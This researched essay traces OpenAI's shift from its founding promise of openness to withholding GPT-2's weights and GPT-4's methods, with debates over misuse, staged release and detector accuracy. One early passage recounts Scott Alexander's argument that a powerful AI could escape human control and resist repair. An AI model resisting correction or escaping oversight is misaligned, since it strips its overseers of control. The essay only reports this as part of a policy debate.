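# OpenAI's 2018 forecast that it would publish less, and its retreat from openness

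## From the founding promise to the 2018 Charter

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other engineers and researchers started it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with a promise to publish its research. In April 2018 OpenAI issued a short statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It has since disclosed far less about its most capable systems. Observers disagree about whether it did so mainly for the reasons it gave in advance or because of competition and money. The early documents are relevant to that dispute because they date from before OpenAI had a product to protect.

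### What a laboratory can share

The word "openness" covers several separate decisions. A laboratory can share its findings, such as the fact that a technique works. It can share details of the method, such as a model's design and training process. It can release its code and data. It can also release the model weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which allow whoever has them to run and modify the model. Or it can let people use the model through its own servers and keep everything else private. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its servers, but it cannot recall a paper or a set of weights after releasing them. People in this debate use "open source" to mean released code, released weights or both, which causes much confusion.

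Soon after OpenAI's founding, researchers began to distinguish between kinds of openness. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". He thought openness about safety techniques and about an organization's goals was plausibly good for both present and future generations. Openness about code and science worried him more, because it could make the race to advanced AI so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that took extra time. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also distinguished between technical materials. She considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because outsiders struggle to rebuild a working system from a paper. She did not list trained weights separately, but OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when it first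 acted on the Charter's forecast.

### The promise of December 2015

Brockman and Sutskever wrote the founding announcement, which OpenAI (2015) published on December 11. They promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. The promise covered findings, methods and code but not data or weights, and it did not require anyone to publish.

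The first version of OpenAI's founding promise carried a safety condition that its present copy of the announcement lacks. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, and there the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. OpenAI's present copy ends at "as possible". The word "safely" may have been gone by December 17, when the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the phrase without it in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), though he may simply have shortened it.

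Altman dropped the condition when he spoke to the press. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that Alexander quoted at length. He reasoned that good people outnumber bad ones, so they could restrain the occasional bad actor if everyone had AI, but that nothing could restrain a single AI far more powerful than the rest.

Altman had been more careful in private. In June 2015 he suggested to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. In an email that November, he wrote that he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The email is weak evidence of what OpenAI adopted, but it does show that Altman had thought about withholding technology, and about who should decide, before he told Levy that everything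 would be available.

### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's answer

Alexander thought the public plan was reckless. He asked readers to imagine a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, so he tests his design for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Good can win only if he has a lead, which he would have if all the best researchers joined him. Suppose Dr. Good discovers the basic principles and publishes them, but holds off building anything until he has tested it. Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on the machine right away, which erases Dr. Good's lead and lets the most careless developer in the world set the pace for everyone.

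How much harm openness does depends on whether two premises hold. The first is a "hard" takeoff, in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time. Alexander argued from evolution that this could happen, since it took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The second is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Computers do what their programmers wrote, which is often not what the programmers meant. A powerful system might resist repair, and tests on an AI as clever as a cow would reveal little about how it would behave once it was smarter than its makers. Alexander granted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would do what Altman wanted and stop one owner from gaining too much power, but he did not think this benefit outweighed the risk of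 human extinction. He hoped the founders at least had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

Hibbard (2016) disagreed. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he defended open-source AI and wanted the public to turn against secret, large-scale projects. He also pointed to the amount of computing that the first human-level AI would require. A careless person who downloaded a program but lacked the machines to run it would pose little of the danger attributed to Dr. Amoral.

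The essay soon reached OpenAI's founders through a competitor. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing and warn him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reprinted the exchange from court documents. Hassabis had an obvious interest in what a new rival gave away, but when Musk forwarded the message, Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, considered the argument on its merits.

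Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He thought "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He read the company's name as a promise that everyone would share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup", which OpenAI (2024) quoted against him when he sued.

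Three weeks after Altman promised to share everything the group developed with the public, Sutskever promised only the benefits and treated sharing the science as optional. His remark on recruitment also gives openness a motive unrelated to benefiting humanity. Bostrom explained that publishing lets researchers build a reputation among peers and future employers. The most talented young researchers gain most from this, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has a selfish reason to let them publish. That reason can stop applying once the laboratory has other ways to attract people.

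Planning to become less open later also has weaknesses. A hard takeoff by definition gives little warning, so a laboratory that plans to close up "as we get closer" may not notice that it is close, and it can't take back what it has already published.

The view soon reached people outside the company. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording, which did not mention recruitment.

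### The early mission page

OpenAI soon put a version of this policy on its website. On an early mission page, it pledged that it would "not keep information private for private benefit" and predicted that in the long term it would create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million, kept a copy of the page.

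This copy of the mission page is undated, but the evidence points to 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) listed the page among the sources for its March 2017 write-up of the grant. The page gives a full-time staff of 60, which falls between the roughly 40 that Brockman gave for the start of 2017 and the 100 he expected by the end of 2018, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The foundation's account suggests that OpenAI's policy had changed. The foundation had disagreed with the emphasis on broad distribution at OpenAI's launch, because institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure. By March 2017 it found OpenAI's newer material consistent with that possibility and knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

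This is the most useful of the early statements to an outsider, because it separates an acceptable reason for secrecy from an unacceptable one and at least mentions a future procedure.

### The Charter's sentence

By early 2018 the founders were worried about Google. After Musk saw a count of conference papers that put Google far ahead, Brockman told him on January 31, "We don't encourage paper writing", although in 2015 Brockman had put his name to a statement that OpenAI would encourage it. The same night Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was by then working for Musk at Tesla, argued that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might only be helping it "for free" by doing research in the open, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever and called Karpathy "exactly right", though he took up Karpathy's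 point that OpenAI needed Tesla's money rather than the one about open research.

Two months later, on April 2, Altman sent Musk the draft of the Charter. Its sentence on publishing was identical to the one OpenAI released. Musk, who had left the board in February, answered "Sounds fine".

The sentence comes last in the Charter and depends on the one before, in which OpenAI commits itself to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The last sentence begins by describing current practice: "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research". "Most" is much less than the "anything" in Altman's interview. "This" refers to the public goods, and publishing was one way of supplying them in 2018. If OpenAI stopped publishing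 and supplied some other public good, it could say that it had kept the commitment.

In the Charter, OpenAI then says it expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but it does not define these terms. "Traditional publishing" presumably means papers detailed enough for others to build on, often with code, but a reader cannot tell whether it includes weights. "Security" could mean that criminals might misuse the research, or that a rival or a foreign state might steal it. OpenAI also does not say how much less it will publish, or when.

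In the last clause, OpenAI expects the same concerns to increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". This is a prediction that sharing such research will matter more, not a commitment to share more of it, although it sounds like an offer to make up for publishing fewer papers on how to build powerful systems.

The forecast concerned research, but in the same year OpenAI also dropped a stated aim of being open about its own plans, without having forecast that change. American nonprofits describe their mission in an annual tax filing, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared OpenAI's filings year by year. In the 2016 filing, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found the same words in the 2017 filing.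 They were gone from the 2018 filing. The deletion does not prove that OpenAI's practice changed, but Bostrom had thought this kind of openness, at least about goals, the safest.

The Charter's sentence offers little guidance on whether to publish a particular paper or model. It sets no threshold, such as a level of ability or a type of danger at which publishing should stop. It does not specify who decides, although in 2015 Altman had meant to give that decision to the board. It also omits the mission page's "formal processes", any commercial or competitive reason, and the pledge against secrecy for private benefit. Karpathy's email shows that a competitive argument had reached at least two of the founders by then, but not that it influenced the drafting. Eight years later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles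 change, but none of his five new principles deals with publishing research.

OpenAI was more exact elsewhere in the Charter, where it used "commit" rather than the "expect" of its sentence on publishing. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

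The Charter's statement that OpenAI expected to publish less is a prediction, although it appears in a list introduced with the words "we commit to the following principles", which could be read as making every item binding. If OpenAI had gone on publishing everything, its forecast would have been wrong, but it would not have broken a commitment. Publishing almost nothing from 2019 on would also have been consistent with the word "reduce".

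The forecast is odd because OpenAI controls the outcome. It could publish less whenever it liked, for any reason, so a fall in publishing does little to vindicate the forecast. But OpenAI also said that safety and security concerns would cause the reduction, and that claim can be checked against each thing it later withheld.

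## GPT-2: withholding the model weights in 2019

OpenAI first acted on its forecast ten months after it published the Charter. On February 14, 2019, it announced a text-writing system called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would misuse it.

### What OpenAI announced and what it held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word from the words before it. It has 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that users of the forum Reddit had shared and others had voted up. GPT-2 had the same design as OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. But it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more and, to some extent, answer questions, summarize and translate without any training for those tasks.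 OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. At other times the model repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

OpenAI held back the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. It released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It said it did this because people could use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam.

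In the announcement, OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and wrote that GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings" of the concerns it had forecast. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, so if withholding the rest was an early case of reduced publishing, the Charter's phrase "traditional publishing" must have covered more than papers.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the weights "an experiment" and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model from the paper, but it hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give other people time to discuss the consequences.

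### The argument over the decision

Many academic researchers reacted badly to the announcement. A day later, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to win press coverage. OpenAI's handling of the press had encouraged that suspicion. It gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025).

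Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the methods behind such models. He thought the first complaint missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step in developing a technology. He had been warning about misuse for some time, but few people took the problem seriously until OpenAI showed a working example.

Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2 to judge whether withholding the weights would achieve anything. OpenAI had trained the earlier GPT on 8 graphics processors in a month. A model ten times larger would need about 80 processors for the same time. That meant renting ten servers at roughly $5,300 each, or about $50,000 in total, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. A team willing to wait ten months could instead buy 8 processors and a machine to hold them for around $20,000.

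On these figures, withholding the weights would give the public at least a couple of months to prepare, and Howard welcomed that. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program are expected to warn the people affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that custom. But the delay would not stop the users he feared most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, because they could easily spend $100,000. It would stop small organizations that might have used the model to recognize and answer such campaigns. Release would bring misuse sooner, while secrecy would weaken the defenses. "Those both sound like bad outcomes to me," Howard said, and he did not know which to prefer.

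Two essays in the online magazine The Gradient took opposite sides. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019), an editor at the magazine, wrote that no AI laboratory had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that deceptive ones, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know about them. This was why, in his view, Photoshop did little lasting damage although any high-school student can use it. Zhang also feared that withholding the model would harm research, because open code lets researchers build on each other's work quickly and check extraordinary claims, and other laboratories might follow OpenAI's example. If OpenAI thought a delay was necessary, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

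Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, worried most about astroturfing, the practice of faking public support for a cause. Fake comments can be short, so it matters little that GPT-2 becomes incoherent over several paragraphs. In the American dispute over net neutrality, nearly identical wording exposed fake comments, and a language model would vary the wording. Zelikman doubted that people could adapt to fake text as they had to fake photographs, because most human communication depends on words. Verifying every user would end anonymity online, and trusting only people one knows would create echo chambers.

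Zelikman's argument is stronger on this point. Readers who know that photographs can be doctored can stop treating them as proof, but readers who know that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may come to distrust the genuine ones too. Zhang's worry about research doesn't depend on the Photoshop comparison, however, and Zelikman made concessions of his own. He expected someone to put a copy online within months, and thought that the corporations and governments with most to gain could build their own. He saw much of the value in rehearsing the decision on "a good toy example" before a more dangerous case came along.

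The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to test, because an honest warning also attracts publicity. Zelikman counted the attention as a benefit, since lawmakers respond to it. Commercial secrecy is a less likely motive, because OpenAI published a paper describing the model and released the weights publicly nine months later.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. In May it announced a staged release of GPT-2, from the smallest version to larger ones, with time between them to study the effects. Meanwhile, it would share the larger versions with selected partners. By November it was calling this its "original staged release plan", although it had not mentioned any later releases in February.

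| Date of release (2019) | Parameters | Count in OpenAI's early posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 14 | 124 million | 117 million |
| May | 355 million | 345 million |
| August | 774 million | 762 million |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |

The early counts differ because OpenAI made an error, which it acknowledged in the notes to its code, OpenAI's *gpt-2*.

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model and how much human help that took. It also considered how soon other groups would publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe. It concluded that the 355-million version carried more risk than the smallest one but substantially less than the full model, and that many groups could already train an equivalent model. OpenAI also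 published text samples from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so that outsiders could study the output of models they could not yet run.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But no one had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. The AI company Hugging Face chose not to release a large model, as did researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who had built a similar system called Grover. Critics were right that others could copy the model, but OpenAI had gained at least six months, partly because some groups that could have released a comparable model chose to respect the delay.

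Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, came to suspect that the delay had led more groups to build copies of the model, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That may be true of some groups, but Grover, one of his examples, fits the explanation poorly, since its makers at first withheld their own large versions.

In November OpenAI released the full model with its code and weights. Other groups had already released larger language models, so this last step can have added little risk. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The training dataset stayed private apart from a sample, and according to Microsoft's model card, *gpt2-medium*, OpenAI has never released it. The concern about misuse that OpenAI gave as its reason in February does not explain this well, because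 keeping the data secret could do little to prevent misuse once anyone could download the finished model.

Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secure. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after the company Stability AI first offered it through a hosted service in 2022.

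### What the studies found

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues (2019), describes the staged release and its partners' research. The best-known result came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real *New York Times* article. Kreps and McCain described the experiment in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article that Majalla republished as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They took the first two paragraphs of a *Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had the public version of GPT-2 continue it 20 times, and picked the three most convincing results. Each of 500 respondents then read the two genuine paragraphs followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest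 of the real story. The most successful continuation convinced 72% of its readers, and the least successful convinced 58%.

The study fairly imitated a propaganda campaign in which people write the false opening and discard the bad drafts, but it did not test GPT-2 working alone and used only one news story. The results also provide little support for withholding the full model, because Kreps and McCain got them with a version that anyone could download. In the post releasing its largest version yet, OpenAI wrote that findings like these made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

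In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter model at 6.07 out of 10, from the 774-million model at 6.72 and from the full model at 6.91. OpenAI called the gap between the two largest marginal and took it as a reason to release the full version. That reasoning is sound but limited, because it compares each release only with the one before. A developer who always reasoned this way could make many small increases without ever assessing their total. Here, most of the increase came with the 774-million model, which OpenAI had already released.

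*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported three experiments in which readers were largely unable to tell machine-written news from human writing, but reading the machine-written news did little to change their views on policy. This suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than the credibility scores alone imply, at least for persuading people through single articles. The finding does not address the flood of fake comments that Zelikman feared.

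Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremist groups could train GPT-2 further on ideological material so that it produced propaganda for several kinds of extremism. The researchers did not show that anyone was attempting this.

OpenAI also built a detector, which identified text from the full model about 95% of the time. That is too low for automatic use. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts would be genuine. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that further training could make a model's text even harder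 to detect.

OpenAI chose which partners got early access, and they were not wholly independent of the company. Kreps and McCain had early access under a non-disclosure agreement, and Miles Brundage, their co-author on the 2020 paper, worked on policy at OpenAI. They disclosed both facts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

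OpenAI also set no threshold in advance for stopping the release, so it is unclear what result would have done so. In August it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the full model. Middlebury then showed that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. That may have been the right decision, given how many others could build such a model.

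### Whether the worry was misplaced

OpenAI's leaders now regard the fear as mistaken but useful. In April 2026 Altman recalled being nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights and wrote, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He added that the worry had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its name for releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adapt to each.

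OpenAI had already offered an explanation for the mistake a year earlier, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and had therefore practiced by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". Brundage, who had helped decide how to release GPT-2 and had since left the company, objected in posts that Nolan quoted. He said that none of the caution was based on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps was already iterative deployment.

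The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. OpenAI justified withholding the weights by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, not a leap to AGI. OpenAI also saw the decision partly as practice, hoping GPT-2 would serve as a case study for later publishing decisions, but preparing for harder cases makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual.

Altman's verdict rests on how little harm followed. In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This only weakly supports the view that the full model had been safe to release all along, because the largest version the public had used by then was half its size. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed. Detectors worked poorly, so a person who posted GPT-2's text under a false name would often have escaped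 notice, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The years after November 2019 are a better test of GPT-2's danger, because anyone could then download the full model. In June 2024, Clark wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that the effects had so far been less significant than the team expected. The team had imagined adversaries as skilled as OpenAI, but few exist. Misuse spread once products with simple interfaces let anyone use the technology. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, that harm should have appeared soon after the full release. By Clark's account it did not, so Altman is probably right that GPT-2 itself posed little danger.

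OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, so it doesn't follow that it decided badly. It could release the weights later, as it did, but it could not recall them once they were out. Withholding them delayed researchers and hobbyists by up to nine months, and a modest chance of serious misuse would have been enough to justify that. The delay could not have lasted much longer in any case, because training costs were falling. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave a figure of about $20 for a model of the same class.

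The stronger criticism is that the team had done too few experiments to support its list of misuses, and Clark admitted this. The team had warned of impersonation, for example, without testing whether GPT-2 could impersonate anyone. The lack of testing made the warning easier to dismiss as marketing, and a laboratory that raises an alarm too early may find it harder to persuade people the next time.

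People can also draw too much reassurance from the episode. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding only that OpenAI had looked silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. Brundage thought the company's 2025 account was starting to establish a burden of proof under which anyone who wanted to hold back a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI had no such evidence about GPT-2 in 2019, so under that standard it would have released the full model on the first day.

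## GPT-4: withholding the methods, and Sutskever's reasons

OpenAI explained how it built GPT-2 while it was holding back the weights. In 2020, it published the methods for GPT-3 but kept the weights. When it released GPT-4, four years after GPT-2, it did not explain how it had built the model.

### GPT-3: a detailed paper and private weights

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published by OpenAI in May 2020, described GPT-3, a language model like GPT-2 but with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. The paper gave the model's number of layers, its training settings and the amount of computation used to train it. It also broke down the training data by source. About 60% of the text the model saw in training came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from Wikipedia, web pages linked on Reddit, and two collections of books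 that the paper did not identify.

A well-funded team could work from a paper like this. Meta built a model of the same size, OPT-175B, and offered its weights to researchers in 2022.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it began offering the model through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and get the model's answer back. OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the model instead: income from the API would help pay for its research, most organizations could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access. Misuse had also been the concern with GPT-2, and controlling access dealt with it better than a delay could. Income was a new reason, which OpenAI had not mentioned in the Charter's sentence on publishing or when it withheld GPT-2.

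In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it the year before, an exclusive license to GPT-3. Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products, while everyone else had to use the API. Fear of misuse does not explain why only one company could have the model, though it might explain why OpenAI wanted a large, careful company to hold it.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

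OpenAI released GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, on March 14, 2023, with a 98-page technical report. In the report, OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar", citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

OpenAI did disclose a few things about how it made GPT-4. It said the model was a Transformer, the general design that most language models use. It also said that the training text was partly public and partly licensed, and that it had filtered out some erotic material. It outlined the main stages of training. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month, complained that the report lacked almost everything needed to understand the architecture.

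OpenAI was more forthcoming about what GPT-4 could do. It published scores on many tests, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed in the top tenth, and a long account of the model's risks and the measures it had taken against them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with setting a precedent by presenting test results, safety disclosures and limitations together. Customers could use the model through ChatGPT's paid version or the API, and OpenAI gave some research institutions access to its systems. According to Silicon Republic (2023), OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

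| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Architecture | Published | Published | General type only |
| Training data | Described; sample released | Described by source and share | Broad categories only |
| Training method | Partly described | Described | Main stages only |
| Training compute | Not given | Published | Withheld |
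| Weights | Released within nine months | Kept; licensed to Microsoft | Kept |
| Test results | Published | Published | Published |
| Risks | Reports during the staged release | Discussed in the paper | Long safety evaluation |
| Public use | Download | API | ChatGPT and API |

OpenAI became secretive about some things before others. By GPT-3 it had stopped releasing weights, but it described that model's training more fully than GPT-2's. The clear drop in what outsiders could learn from its papers came with GPT-4.

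### Sutskever's explanation

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision in two interviews published the day after the release. In one, with James Vincent of The Verge (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*), he called the reasons for secrecy "self evident" and cited competition first. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to develop, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models grew more powerful, because at some point anyone who wanted to could easily use them to do great harm.

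Vincent then asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever replied. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI will eventually be extremely powerful, open-sourcing it makes no sense. He expected this to be "completely obvious to everyone" within a few years. The point was still in dispute in September 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) recorded that Washington had recently debated a ban on open models and decided against it.

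Sutskever conceded to Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that open-sourcing models helps people develop safeguards, because more people would study the models. He said OpenAI gave academic and research institutions access for that reason.

In the other interview, with *Fortune*, Sutskever put the secrecy down primarily to competition. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says ...*, reported that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its achievement quickly. Sutskever expected limiting information for safety to become important later, as models gained more harmful abilities. He revealed little about the methods, answering "We just teach it not to hallucinate" when Kahn asked how OpenAI had made the model fabricate facts less often.

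Two of his colleagues told Kahn slightly more. Jakub Pachocki thought the model's greater size and larger body of training data were part of the reason. Ryan Lowe described about six months of further training to make the model safer and easier to use. In those months, people rated GPT-4's answers, and the team trained the model toward answers predicted to get high ratings. The team also used conversations that GPT-4 had generated and feedback from ChatGPT's users. Kahn saw that feedback as a commercial advantage, since rivals without such a popular product would struggle to collect it.

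Sutskever explained his position more fully that April in a talk at Stanford University, published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He began with the case for open-sourcing AI, that it prevents "concentration of power in the hands of those who are building the AI". He thought open-sourcing was "a great thing" while models were not very capable, but that nobody should open-source a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from the paperwork and the lease to hiring technicians and combining the results of experiments. He said there was a level of capability between the two beyond which releasing a model would be obviously irresponsible, though people could debate where it was.

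His host asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or because it needed cash from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. He said "it goes in phases" and called this one "the competitive phase".

Within about six weeks, Sutskever told three interviewers that competition was the main reason for withholding GPT-4's methods. The admission is credible because safety, which the Charter had already given as a reason to publish less, would have been a more flattering explanation. His answer also conflicts with OpenAI's pledge, on its early mission page, not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could reply that its commercial success paid for a mission meant to benefit everyone, but that defense would excuse almost any trade secret.

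### Does a future danger justify secrecy now?

If open-sourcing a model is good below some level of capability, and GPT-4 was below that level, then Sutskever's safety argument applies to later models and gives no direct reason to withhold GPT-4.

The argument can be repaired, however, by distinguishing weights from methods. Obtaining a weak model's weights gives someone only that model, but learning how OpenAI trained it could help them build a stronger one on a larger computer. A laboratory that expects its successors to GPT-4 to be dangerous therefore has some reason to keep its methods secret before the danger arises, since it can't take them back afterward. Alexander made a similar argument in 2015, that publishing the basic principles gives away the careful researcher's lead.

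On this view, competition and safety overlap somewhat as reasons, because a laboratory with a lead can test its models for longer. OpenAI did spend about six months on GPT-4 after its initial training. But Sutskever talked about how hard GPT-4 had been to make and how many companies wanted to do the same, not about having more time for testing.

Even the repaired argument applies only to information that would help someone build a more powerful system. It is a strong reason to withhold a new training technique but a much weaker one to withhold the names of the companies that supplied licensed text, and OpenAI used a single sentence to withhold both. The argument also has to be weighed against the downside of keeping outsiders from studying a model that millions of people already use, which Sutskever acknowledged exists.

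Vincent had asked about sharing research, but Sutskever answered about open-sourcing, which obscured a possible compromise. OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3 without releasing the model's weights to the public, so it could have withheld GPT-4's weights and still published details of its methods.

Sutskever also left the problem of concentrated power unresolved. He said that openness guards against it, but that laboratories should stop being open once AI becomes very powerful, which is when a few companies' control of it would matter most. In that answer he proposed no replacement for openness.

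### What had OpenAI been wrong about?

The admission of error fits poorly with Sutskever's email of January 2016, in which he already planned for OpenAI to become less open as AI came closer. If OpenAI was following that plan, its secrecy in 2023 was the next step rather than the correction of a mistake.

Sutskever may have meant that the company's public promise was wrong, since Altman had offered to share anything the group developed with everyone. That is the most natural way to reconcile the two statements, and it would make "we" more accurate than "I". He could also have meant that OpenAI should never have open-sourced anything, but that fits poorly with his praise, a month later, for open-sourcing less capable models. Readers in March 2023 could not easily have noticed the conflict between the statements, because OpenAI did not publish the email until the following year.

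By 2023, Sutskever's argument required only that models would become powerful and that some people would want to do harm with them. It no longer depended on a hard takeoff or on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. Having fewer assumptions makes the newer argument easier to accept, but it is also less useful for deciding when to stop publishing, because a gradual rise in power has no obvious cutoff.

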